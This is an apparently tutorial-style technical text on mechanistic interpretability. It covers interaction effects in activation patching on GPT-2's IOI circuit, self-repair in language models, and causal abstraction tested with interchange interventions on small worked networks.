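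$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^{\top}\, \bar{H}\, \delta_B, \qquad |\text{INT}| \le \kappa\,\|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|$$

Here $\kappa$ is the largest absolute second derivative of $\Psi$ in any direction at any point of $P$, and $\bar{H}$ is the average Hessian over $P$. The interaction is at most the size of the change in the component, times the size of the change in everything that bypasses it, times the greatest curvature of the later computation between the four runs. It is zero if the component or the bypass doesn't change, or if the later layers act on this region as a linear function plus a constant.

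In the four-node network, $B$ changes by 4, its bypass $A$ changes by 2, and the mixed second derivative of the output is 1. The formula gives 4 × 1 × 2 = 8, which is the interaction found above.

Attribution patching also goes wrong because of curvature, but a different part of it. Its error depends on how the output curves as the component alone changes, while the interaction depends on how the component's slope changes with the rest of the network. The error can therefore be zero even when the interaction is not. With $A$ fixed at 1, the output of the four-node network is linear in $B$, so attribution patching estimates the denoising effect of 8 exactly, but noising would have returned 16, which can't be inferred from that estimate.

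The bound applies to networks whose later layers have continuous second derivatives. Vaidyanathan and colleagues check this for the usual components of current transformers, including softmax, layer normalisation and the activation functions GeLU and SwiGLU. The bound doesn't cover networks with ReLU units, because ReLU isn't differentiable at zero, but the formula that computes INT from four runs still holds for them.

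### Interactions in GPT-2

How much the direction matters in practice depends on the task. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked components by PIE and by NIE, the two rankings for subject–verb agreement had a correlation of 0.996, so either direction would have given nearly the same ranking. On IOI, with corrupted sentences that contain three unrelated names (pABC), the correlation was 0.509. In GPT-2 medium it was 0.15, so one ranking barely predicts the other.

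The heads of the IOI circuit show where the disagreement comes from. The table gives each head's average effects on the logit difference over the 1,000 sentence pairs, with its rank among all 144 heads in brackets.

| Head | Group | PIE (denoising) | NIE (noising) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
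| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 (7) | 0.451 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

Head 9.9 has the largest pure indirect effect in the model. Placing its clean output in an otherwise corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575. Corrupting it in the clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, because the interaction cancels nearly nine-tenths of the effect. Corrupting head 9.6 in the clean run raises the logit difference by 0.473 on average, even though the head's clean output on its own pushes towards the right name.

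Heads 8.6, 5.5 and 4.11 show the opposite pattern, since denoising them has almost no effect and noising them has a large one. These heads help detect the repeated name or steer the name movers away from it. The corrupted sentence repeats no name and normally contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so a signal about where to look cannot bring "Mary" to the output.

These are averages, and the effects vary a good deal across sentence pairs. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the PIE is larger than its mean.

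#### Interactions between groups

INT describes how a component interacts with the rest of the model taken as a whole. To find out which other components are responsible, an experimenter has to patch them together. For two sets of components $A$ and $B$, Vaidyanathan and colleagues define a cross-interaction, xINT, by

$$\text{effect of noising both} = \text{NIE}(A) + \text{NIE}(B) + \text{xINT}(A, B)$$

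The signs of xINT are opposite to those of INT. An AND gate has an xINT of −1, because noising both inputs has no more effect than noising one, and an OR gate has an xINT of +1.

The most striking result comes from splitting the model's 144 heads into the 26 in the IOI circuit and the 118 outside it. Noising the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, and did less damage than noising the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 sentence pairs. Noising only the outside heads lowered it by 1.44, so the cross-interaction is −2.52. The outside heads therefore raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact. When the circuit is noised, they push the model towards the wrong name, and noising them too raises the logit difference by 1.08, so no single importance score for these heads is right in both situations.

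Cross-interactions between individual heads fit much of what Wang and colleagues found. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head have a negative xINT, as expected if the S-inhibition heads rely on a signal from the others. The backup heads fit less well. Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 have a negative INT, which looks like redundancy with the name movers, but noising the three name movers changes their effects by no more than 0.02. Head 10.2 has a much weaker INT of −0.07, yet its NIE rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are noised. A head's own INT therefore does not predict which head will replace which.

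The pattern also appears outside IOI. Given a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small has to continue with a number above 32. Earlier work on this task described the first few MLPs mainly as a chain, each building on those before it. Removing MLP 1 lowers the score by 0.374 and removing MLP 2 lowers it by 0.517, but removing both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Each partly compensates for the loss of the other, so testing them one at a time understates their combined effect.

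### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers knew of this difficulty before activation patching existed, and call it overdetermination. On David Lewis's counterfactual account of causation, an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, brings a standard counterexample to this account into interpretability. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so by this test neither caused it to break. Similarly, if two neurons can each drive a later one close to its ceiling, noising either one alone would show little effect.

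In preemption, a related case, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's would have broken it. Backup heads resemble Billy's rock, since they act only when something has removed the name movers.

Mueller recommends both suppressing components where they are active and injecting activity where they are not, which generalises the advice to patch in both directions. This works for overdetermination, where denoising finds both causes, but it doesn't fully solve preemption. If a backup component is inactive on the clean input, its clean activation doesn't carry the answer, so copying it into the corrupted run restores nothing. Noising the component also changes nothing, so both measured effects are zero, as is their difference. Removing the main component first and testing again does find the backup, which is how Wang and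 colleagues discovered the backup heads. An artificially strong activation might also reveal it, but the component may never produce such a value.

Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push towards the same answer, their contributions usually add up, so patching any one of them has some effect. The two MLPs above are an example, since they overlap but removing either one still visibly hurts performance.

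Single patches can also miss causes that lie further back. In Mueller's example, a hiker sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks, and survives. His survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but he would have survived without the boulder too. Dependence does not always carry through a chain, so a component can influence an important later component while hardly changing the output. In the small model Pythia-70M, an earlier study had found a feature that helps to continue numbered lists, but nothing feeding into it. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on that feature's activation instead of the output. The new circuit had detectors for individual numbers, followed by detectors for sequences of numbers and then detectors for increasing sequences.

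### Self-repair

Work on self-repair showed that compensation is common and comes from several sources. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. For each layer, they measured how much its output adds to the logit of the model's preferred token through the direct path, and how far that logit falls when activations from other prompts replace the layer's output, which is an ordinary noising patch. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. They had expected it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disrupt later layers that use it.

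Later layers were making up the difference. In one example, after the removal of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more than it had before. Late MLPs, which normally push the preferred token's logit down, also pushed less hard. In the middle layers these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model had been trained without dropout, which rules out dropout as a necessary cause of backup behaviour. (The paper calls the result of the noising patch a total effect, because it counts the change to the layer itself as the treatment. In this section's terms it is an NIE.)

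In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single heads in several model families on ordinary text. They measured self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If removing a head that contributes 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many later-layer heads, but it was incomplete on average and erratic from token to token. On some tokens, it exceeded the head's direct contribution, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

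Part of this repair comes from normalization rather than from backup components. Before computing logits, the network divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, and dividing by a smaller number amplifies the remaining evidence for the answer. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that, averaged over many layers, this rescaling alone offsets about 30% of a head's direct contribution. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, replacing its output with output from other text shrank the stream in about 91% of cases, and replacing it with zero shrank the stream in every case.

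This result made the researchers doubt their initial assumption that self-repair is more than a side effect. A negative interaction may therefore come from either a second mechanism for the same task or a division at the end of the network. They were not very worried about circuit discovery, because a few heads matter far more than the rest, so a head whose score drops by 70% usually still stands out. In the IOI measurements, however, head 9.9 lost 89% of its effect and fell to 12th place, and the effect of head 9.6 changed sign.

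### Removing the interaction or reporting it

The interaction may mix other components' behaviour into a component's score, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that every way of removing it hides something. Denoising removes the interaction because it returns only the PIE. But of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads in the IOI circuit, only head 5.5 is among the top 26 by PIE, while all nine are in the top 26 by NIE. Noising fails on other heads. It drops the four backup heads that behave most like name movers from ranks 4–12 by PIE to ranks 15–128.

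A researcher could instead choose a corrupted sentence closer to the clean one. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues did this with symmetric token replacement, the interactions nearly vanished and the two rankings almost agreed. But both rankings left out all four induction heads, so the low interaction was a sign that the experiment no longer tested part of the mechanism.

Patching larger units also reduces the problem, but the limit of this approach is patching the whole stream. An exhaustive search over groups would account for every interaction, but it is infeasible because even a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets with two or more members.

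The positive case for reporting interactions comes from epidemiology. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, contrast two diseases. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer, but in their simplified account it heals if the reflux stops. The inflammation therefore matters only while the reflux continues, so the effect through it is entirely an interaction. Radiation can cause infertility by damaging the gonads, and the damage persists after the exposure ends, so this is a pure indirect effect. A doctor would want to know which kind of disease a patient has, but a score that removed the interaction would show no role for inflammation in the cancer.

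In the IOI circuit, the sign and size of the interaction term are largely consistent within the groups of heads that Wang and colleagues had identified by other means. The term is negative for the name movers, positive with a PIE near zero for the heads that detect repetition, and positive with a negative PIE for the negative name movers. Neither the PIE nor the NIE alone separates these groups.

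That is good evidence that interactions can be informative when the roles are already known, but weaker evidence that they can reveal unknown roles. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that IOI in GPT-2 small is unusually modular, and that they could interpret the signs only because Wang and colleagues had already knocked out heads in groups. If a function were spread over many components, each interaction term would mix several relationships. Even in IOI the sign is ambiguous, because the induction heads and the negative name movers both have a positive INT, but for different reasons.

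The interaction is still worth measuring even if we can't interpret it. The clean and corrupted runs are the same for every component, so finding INT for all 144 heads takes 288 patched runs per sentence pair instead of 144. A single score fairly summarizes what a component does on those inputs if the two directions agree, but if they disagree, as they do for head 9.9, a published score needs to be labeled with the direction that produced it. A component that acts only after another has failed can still score zero in both directions.

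## When one causal model is an abstraction of another

Indirect effects and interaction terms measure how much a component matters to the output, but not what it computes. To test a claim about what a component computes, a researcher compares the network, treated as a low-level model L, with the candidate algorithm, written as a high-level causal model H. The comparison has to cover interventions as well as inputs, because two models can give the same output on every input and still give different outputs under an intervention.

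### Two routes to the same state

The definition in use today goes back to *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017), which motivates it with a failure from medicine. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and put patients on diets to raise or lower it. Some trials found that higher total cholesterol increased heart disease, and others found the opposite. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL. The current consensus is that LDL harms the heart and HDL protects it, so two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects. "Raise total cholesterol" can therefore describe different interventions, and a causal model that contains only the total can't predict their effects.

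Temperature is a better variable because someone who wants to know how heating affects pressure can ignore the individual particles. A litre of gas contains about 10²² of them, and their motions can produce a given temperature in countless ways.

To state the difference formally, Rubenstein and colleagues use two maps. The state map τ takes a complete state of the low-level model, with a value for every variable, to a complete state of the high-level model. The intervention map ω takes low-level interventions to high-level ones. For models without randomness, such as neural networks, Geiger and colleagues write the central condition as

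$$\tau\big(\text{Solve}(L_i)\big) = \text{Solve}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

Here $L_i$ is the low-level model under intervention $i$, and Solve returns the resulting state. The left side is the high-level state we get by intervening on the network and then translating the resulting state, and the right side is the one we get by translating the intervention and then applying it to the algorithm. H is an exact transformation of L if the two sides are equal for every intervention that ω translates. In the original version the inputs are random, so the condition compares probability distributions instead of single states.

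For cholesterol, τ adds LDL and HDL together. Two diets that raise the total equally translate to the same intervention on total cholesterol, so the right-hand side of the equation is the same for both. The left-hand sides differ in the amount of heart disease, so the equation fails for at least one diet.

Rubenstein and colleagues also require that every high-level intervention have a low-level counterpart and that ω preserve order: if one low-level intervention extends another by fixing more variables, its translation must extend the other's translation. Suppose $X_1$ is always 1 and the high-level model tracks only the sum $X_1 + X_2$. Setting $X_2$ to 0 fixes the sum at 1, and setting $X_1$ to 0 as well fixes it at 0. The second intervention extends the first, but their translations fix the sum at different values, so the order requirement excludes such pairs. Not every later theory requires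 ω to preserve order; *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), for example, does not.

### What an exact transformation still allows

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argue that this definition is too permissive. In one of their examples, two unrelated models each have a single input that occurs with probability 1, and no interventions are allowed. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other, because τ can map every state of one model to the only state that ever occurs in the other, in either direction.

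They remove this problem by requiring the condition to hold for every probability distribution over inputs, but another remains. For example, two models might each have variables $X_1$ and $X_2$. In the first, $X_2$ copies $X_1$. In the second, both values come from outside the model and neither variable affects the other. The researcher may set only $X_1$ in the first model, and may only set both variables to the same value in the second. The map τ leaves every state unchanged, and ω pairs "set $X_1$ to 1" with "set both to 1". Because the allowed interventions don't match, each model counts as a transformation of the other, even though only the first contains a causal link.

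Beckers and Halpern solve this by deriving ω from τ. A low-level intervention has a translation only if τ maps the states compatible with it onto exactly the states compatible with some high-level intervention. In one of their examples, 99 voters fall into three groups of 33, and the high-level model includes only the number of people in each group who vote for a proposition. Fixing all 33 votes in a group has a translation because it fixes the group's total. If only one person's vote is fixed, the total is narrowed but not determined, so the intervention has no translation.

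Part of this criticism depends on the framework. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) replies that the point about probabilities doesn't apply to its theory, which imposes consistency independently of them. That point also matters little for neural networks, because an experimenter can run any input. But a loose choice of interventions can still hide differences between a network and an algorithm. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives a case in which a high-level model is still an exact transformation under the same τ after one of its causal links is removed.

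Some sensible simplifications work only for a restricted set of interventions. Beckers and Halpern describe a falling object first by its velocity, height and mass, and then by its kinetic and potential energy. The energies are a legitimate summary if an experimenter always sets all three low-level variables together. If the experimenter sets only the mass, the energies could still take any values, so the derived ω maps the intervention to no intervention. But at a given velocity and height, changing the mass changes both energies, so an intervention on mass cannot be assigned to just one of them.

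### Alignments and constructive abstraction

The notion that Beckers and Halpern expect to be most common in practice avoids this by grouping the low-level variables so that no variable belongs to two groups. They call it constructive abstraction, and Geiger and colleagues base their account of neural networks on it. In their version, the researcher specifies an alignment, which has two parts:

- A partition Π of the low-level variables into cells that do not overlap. Each high-level variable $X$ has a non-empty cell $\Pi_X$. Low-level variables with no high-level counterpart go into a leftover cell, $\Pi_\bot$.
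- A value map $\pi_X$ for each high-level variable, which turns the values in its cell into a value of $X$. The map has to reach every value of $X$, but it can be undefined for some values of the cell.

The alignment determines both τ and ω. τ translates a state by applying each value map to its cell and ignoring the leftover cell. ω translates an intervention that fixes whole cells by applying the same maps to the fixed values. H is a constructive abstraction of L under an alignment if it is an exact transformation of L under the resulting τ and ω. The researcher chooses the alignment but cannot then choose a convenient ω.

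Constructive abstraction is the narrowest notion in Beckers and Halpern's series. Strong abstraction, the next broader notion, requires a low-level counterpart for every possible high-level intervention but doesn't require a partition. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that the two coincide under a few technical conditions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) presents examples that it classes as strong but not constructive.

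Requiring separate cells is restrictive for neural networks because one neuron often contributes to several concepts, much as mass contributes to both energies. Geiger and colleagues therefore first use an invertible function, called an alignment map, to re-express activations in new coordinates, and then partition those coordinates.

### A network that passes

A small network takes three bits $a$, $b$ and $c$. It has two hidden units, $h_1 = a + b$ and $h_2 = c$, and it outputs 1 if $h_1 + h_2 = 3$ and 0 otherwise. It therefore outputs 1 only if all three bits are 1. The proposed algorithm is (A AND B) AND C, with an intermediate variable $P$ = A AND B.

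The alignment assigns $a$, $b$, $c$ and the output to their obvious counterparts, with 1 mapped to true. It assigns $h_1$ to $P$, with 2 mapped to true and 0 and 1 mapped to false. It puts $h_2$ in the leftover cell.

We can test one intervention on the input (0, 1, 1), where $h_1$ is normally 1 and the network outputs 0. If we overwrite $h_1$ with 2, its value on the input (1, 1, 0), the hidden units sum to 3 and the output becomes 1. In the algorithm's terms, A is now false, while B, C, $P$ and the output are true.

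The other route begins by translating the intervention, which becomes "set $P$ to true". On the input (false, true, true), the algorithm then computes true AND true, which is true. Both routes give the same state, even though $P$ no longer matches the value of A.

The network's output depends only on $h_1$ and $h_2$, and $h_2$ always equals $c$, so six cases cover every intervention on $h_1$ that the alignment translates.

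| $h_1$ | $P$ | $c$ | $h_1 + h_2$ | Network output | $P$ AND C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |
| 0 | false | 1 | 1 | 0 | false |
| 1 | false | 0 | 1 | 0 | false |
| 1 | false | 1 | 2 | 0 | false |
| 2 | true | 0 | 2 | 0 | false |
| 2 | true | 1 | 3 | 1 | true |

Unless someone overwrites it, $h_1$ equals 2 exactly when $a$ and $b$ are both 1, so $P$ is also correct in ordinary runs. Intervening on the output sets it to the same value in both models. The algorithm is therefore a constructive abstraction of the network.

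This holds only for values of $h_1$ that some input produces. If an experimenter forced $h_1$ to 3 with $c = 0$, the network would output 1, but the algorithm outputs false whenever C is false, so no reading of 3 as a value of $P$ would make the two agree. Geiger and colleagues allow for this by leaving their value maps for intermediate variables undefined at values that no input produces.

The algorithm A AND (B AND C) gives the same answer on all eight inputs, so output tests cannot separate the two algorithms. However, it uses an intermediate variable $Q$ for B AND C. On (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) the hidden units have the same values, $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 1$, but $Q$ is false on the first input and true on the second. No function of the hidden units therefore returns the value of $Q$, so no assignment of hidden units to $Q$ makes this algorithm an abstraction of the network.

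### Marginalisation, variable merge and value merge

Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment is a combination of three operations, each of which discards a different kind of detail.

Marginalisation removes variables and connects their causes directly to their effects. In the three-bit network it removes $h_2$, so the output depends directly on $c$. Rubenstein and colleagues proved that a modeller can always remove a variable that affects no other variable. In a model without cycles, a modeller can also always remove a variable that no allowed intervention sets. The unit $h_2$ meets this second condition because the alignment translates no intervention on it.

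Variable merge joins the variables in a cell into one variable, whose value is the list of their old values. The list loses no information, but an experimenter must set all of its entries together. The three-bit network needs no variable merge because each of its cells contains a single variable.

Value merge treats several values of a variable as one, as when 0 and 1 both become "false". Geiger and colleagues cite an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo that supports merging values. Someone trains a bird to peck at anything red, and the bird pecks at a crimson target. Calling crimson the cause is misleading, because the bird would also have pecked at scarlet. A variable that merges all shades of red is a better cause of the pecking.

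Merging values preserves the effects of interventions only if the merged values have the same effects on everything that remains in the model. The values 0 and 1 of $h_1$ meet this requirement, since both give an output of 0 whatever $c$ is. Pairs of LDL and HDL levels with the same total don't meet it, since they can have different effects. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that replacing a group of variables with their average preserves the effects of interventions in linear models where each variable in the group has the same total effect on the variables downstream. LDL and HDL don't satisfy that condition because their effects are opposite.

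### A network that fails

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the three operations with a network that computes the larger of two positive numbers:

$$Y_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad Y_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad Y_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$$

$$Z = \tfrac{1}{2}(Y_1 + Y_2 + Y_3)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, so $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ always add up to the absolute difference between the inputs. Adding this difference to the sum of the inputs and halving the result gives the larger input. For the inputs (3, 1), the hidden units are 2, 0 and 4, and the output is 3.

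They simplify this network in three steps. They marginalise $Y_3$, which gives $Z = \tfrac{1}{2}(Y_1 + Y_2 + x_1 + x_2)$. They merge $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ into one variable, $Y^*$. Then they merge the values of $Y^*$ into a single bit, which is 1 if $x_1 \ge x_2$ and 0 otherwise. In the reduced model, $Z$ is $x_1$ when the bit is 1 and $x_2$ when it is 0, which is the right answer on every input. A person would probably also describe the task as finding out which number is larger and returning it.

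They present each of these models as a constructive abstraction of the one before. The first two steps are sound, but the following calculation, which is not from their paper, shows that the last is not. We take (3, 1) as the base input and (1, 3) as the source input, and copy the values of $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ from the source run into the base run.

| | Base (3, 1) | Source (1, 3) | Base with hidden values from source |
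|---|---|---|---|
| $Y_1$, $Y_2$ | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Network output | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bit in the reduced model | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output of the reduced model | 3 | 3 | 1 |

After the swap, the network computes ½(0 + 2 + 3 + 1) = 3. The reduced model's bit is 0, so it returns $x_2 = 1$. The original network, where $Y_3$ keeps its base value of 4, also outputs ½(0 + 2 + 4) = 3.

The hidden units contain information about which number is larger, since $Y_1$ is positive only when $x_1$ is larger. But the output unit adds $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, so it depends only on the size of the difference between the two numbers. The swap reversed the sign of the difference and left its size at 2, so the output did not change.

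A different formula for $Z$ would not fix the reduced model. The input (1, 6) gives hidden values of 0 and 5, which also correspond to a bit of 0. Copying those values into the run on (3, 1) produces an output of 4.5 instead of 3. As with total cholesterol, the effect of setting the bit depends on which underlying values it stands for, so no high-level rule that uses only the bit in their place can return both outputs.

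Another value merge does work. Let $D$ be $Y_1 + Y_2$, so that the high-level model computes $D = |x_1 - x_2|$ and then $Z = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2 + D)$. Any two pairs of hidden values with the same sum have the same effect on the output, so interventions agree at both levels. This algorithm does not compute which number is larger. It describes the network better than the one-bit version does, though it is a less natural way to describe the task.

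In the last step, the paper also mistakenly defines the bit as 1 when $Y_1 \ge 0$, a condition that a ReLU output always satisfies. Under this definition, the alignment would translate the network's state on (1, 3) as a bit of 1, while the reduced model computes 0, so the two would disagree even without any intervention on a hidden unit. The condition $Y_2 = 0$ gives the intended bit. The calculation above already uses that bit, so correcting the threshold doesn't repair the abstraction.

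### Why matching behaviour is not enough

A network's input-output behaviour is itself an abstraction of the network. Marginalising everything between the inputs and the outputs leaves only the function from one to the other, and this can be done for any network. Geiger and colleagues use this to include methods that explain a network by its behaviour alone within causal abstraction. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to a network's outputs near one input, so it gives the same explanation for any two networks that behave alike, even if they work differently inside.

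Abstraction comes in degrees between the full mechanism and the bare behaviour. Geiger and colleagues show this with bubble sort, an algorithm that repeatedly passes through a list and swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order. Marginalising the individual comparisons leaves a model of the list after each pass. Merging the passes, and then keeping only the value each position settles on, leaves a model that turns an unsorted list into a sorted one. Every model in this series describes the process accurately, but the later ones include less detail about how it works.

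An intermediate variable adds claims because it adds interventions to the domain of ω. The three-bit network has eight inputs, so a behavioural test has eight cases. Copying $h_1$ from a source input to a base input gives 64 combinations. In eight of these, the source and base are the same input, so the copy changes nothing and the test is only behavioural. Success on those eight does not guarantee success on the other 56.

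Ordinary runs produce only matching combinations of inputs and hidden values. In the maximum network, a bit of 0 never occurs with the input (3, 1) unless someone intervenes. An algorithm can give the wrong output for that combination and still be right on every input. The intervention creates the combination, and the two models must then agree on the result. This is a demanding test, and it assumes that a network's response to a state it would never reach by itself is relevant to what it computes on ordinary inputs.

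### Approximate abstraction

Exact agreement is too strict a requirement for most scientific models. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) uses the example of an earlier study that reduced maps of wind speed and sea temperature across the equatorial Pacific to two variables. One state of the temperature variable matched what climatologists call El Niño. The reduced model was informative about how wind affects temperature, but its predictions were only approximately right. The ideal gas law is likewise a useful but approximate abstraction of real gases.

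Geiger and colleagues replace the yes-or-no condition with a score:

$$\mathbb{S}_{i \sim \mathbb{P}}\Big[\text{Sim}\big(\tau(\text{Solve}(L_i)),\ \text{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)})\big)\Big]$$

Sim measures the similarity or distance between the results of the two routes, $\mathbb{P}$ is a probability distribution over interventions, and $\mathbb{S}$ is a statistic such as the mean. Interchange intervention accuracy is the special case in which Sim is 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{S}$ is the mean.

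The choice of statistic can matter a good deal. In one of their examples, the low-level model adds two whole numbers, and the high-level model adds only multiples of ten. If τ rounds each number down to a multiple of ten, the low-level sum 17 + 28 = 45 becomes 40, while the high-level model computes 10 + 20 = 30. The high-level model is off by 10 when the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of digits, and is exact otherwise. The largest error is therefore 10, and the mean error is 4.5 if all pairs are equally likely. (The paper's formula for τ takes remainders instead of rounding down, which doesn't fit the stated values of the high-level variables, but the mean error comes out the same.) Beckers and colleagues use the largest error, which suits cases where a single bad prediction would do serious harm, because a mean can hide a rare but serious failure.

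The distribution over interventions matters even more. If $\mathbb{P}$ includes only interventions on the inputs, the one-bit model of the maximum network gets a perfect score. If the inputs are whole numbers from 1 to 3 and $\mathbb{P}$ is uniform over the 81 combinations of base and source, copying $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ gives matching outputs in only 19 of them, or 23%. Those are exactly the combinations in which $x_1 - x_2$ is the same for the base and the source, so copying leaves both hidden units unchanged. A sample with more of these combinations would raise the score without making the one-bit model more accurate.

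## Interchange interventions as a test of an algorithmic hypothesis

Scoring an abstraction requires many interventions on the network, each with a matching intervention on the algorithm. Interchange interventions provide both. The researcher picks a base input and a source input, then runs the network on the base input with one component set to the activation it has on the source input. The researcher makes the matching swap in the algorithm, using the same two inputs, and compares the outputs. If they differ, the hypothesis fails on that pair of inputs.

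### The same swap in two models

In the model that adds three numbers, forcing $S_1$ to 9 on the input (1, 2, 3) raised the output from 6 to 12. The input (4, 5, 6) produces that 9 by itself, so the same result comes from swapping $S_1$ between the two inputs: 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Suppose a network that adds three numbers stores $x + y$ at some location $L_1$. Copying the activation at $L_1$ from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3) must then also give 12. For an algorithm $C$, a network $N$, a base input $a$ and a source input $a'$, Geiger and colleagues test whether

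$$C^{\,S_1 \leftarrow a'}(a) = N^{\,L_1 \leftarrow a'}(a)$$

If each number is between 0 and 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs to check.

Agreement on every pair shows that $L_1$ carries the sum, because the output follows the source's $x + y$. It also shows that any trace of $z$ at $L_1$ has no effect, because the output always uses the base's $z$. A probe, a classifier trained to read information off activations, might detect both the sum and $z$ without showing whether the network uses either.

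An algorithm with several intermediate variables also allows interventions on more than one of them at once. Geiger and colleagues' general definition uses source inputs $s_1, \dots, s_k$ and disjoint sets of variables $X_1, \dots, X_k$. The intervention fixes each $X_j$ at its value on $s_j$ while the model runs on the base input. It is called a single-source interchange intervention if $k = 1$ and multi-source if $k > 1$.

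Single-source tests can miss errors that multi-source tests catch. Suppose a network copies an input bit $x$ into three hidden units and outputs their majority value, and someone claims that the first two units have no effect on the output. Replacing either unit's value with its value from another input leaves two units at the base value, so the output doesn't change and the claim passes every single-source test. But if the base is 0 and both units are given the value 1 from other inputs, the network outputs 1. The claim fails on two of the eight combinations of one base and two sources.

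### Translating hidden values

The definition of abstraction requires a map from hidden values to values of the algorithm's variables, and nobody can write one by hand for a vector of several hundred numbers. Geiger and colleagues build the map from ordinary runs. The researcher specifies which part of the network belongs to each variable and how the inputs correspond, then runs the network and the algorithm on every input. The map takes each hidden value that occurs to the value of the algorithm's variable on the same input.

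In the three-bit AND network, where $h_1 = a + b$, this procedure translates 2 as "true" and 0 and 1 as "false" if the variable is $a$ AND $b$. If the variable is $a$ alone, the procedure would have to translate 1 as both "true" and "false", because the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) both give $h_1 = 1$, but $a$ is 1 on the first and 0 on the second. The alignment therefore fails before any values are swapped.

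A large network will nearly always pass this check. Two different inputs rarely produce exactly the same vector of real numbers, so a consistent translation almost always exists, even if it is only a lookup table. Evidence for the hypothesis therefore has to come from the swaps.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) summarises them as the expected rate of agreement between the outputs:

$$\text{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim \mathbb{P}}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[\text{out}(L_i) = \text{out}(H_{\omega(i)})\big]\Big]$$

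Here $\mathbb{P}$ is the distribution from which the researcher draws interchange interventions, and the indicator is 1 when the translated network output equals the algorithm's output. In practice the researcher doesn't have to compute the map for hidden values, because the base and source already determine both swaps.

IIA compares only outputs, so it can be high even when the algorithm includes a variable that the network doesn't have. Suppose the AND network also had a hidden unit that is always 0, and the proposed algorithm also computed whether the number of ones in the input is odd but never used the result. Aligning that unit with that variable doesn't lower IIA, since swapping either one changes no output. The alignment fails the full definition, because 0 would have to mean both "odd" and "even".

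### Scoring the three-bit network

After a swap of $h_1$, the AND network outputs 1 only if $a$ and $b$ are both 1 in the source and $c$ is 1 in the base. The algorithm (A AND B) AND C gives the same output when its intermediate variable takes its value from the source, so the correct alignment succeeds on all 64 pairs of base and source.

Suppose a researcher instead aligns $h_1$ with a variable that copies $a$, in an algorithm that outputs 1 if this copy, $b$ and $c$ are all 1. This alignment has no consistent value map, but it still scores 56 out of 64. A network that always outputs 0 also scores 56 when tested against the correct algorithm. If the researcher aligns an idle unit in the working AND network with $a$ AND $b$ and swaps that unit, the score is 52.

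The scores are high because the output is usually 0, with or without a swap. Splitting the pairs by whether the swap changes the algorithm's output makes the difference visible:

| What the researcher tests | All pairs | Output should change | Output should stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND network, $h_1$ as $a$ AND $b$ | 64/64 | 12/12 | 52/52 |
| AND network, $h_1$ as $a$ alone | 56/64 | 6/8 | 50/56 |
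| AND network, idle unit as $a$ AND $b$ | 52/64 | 0/12 | 52/52 |
| Network that always outputs 0, $h_1$ as $a$ AND $b$ | 56/64 | 6/12 | 50/52 |

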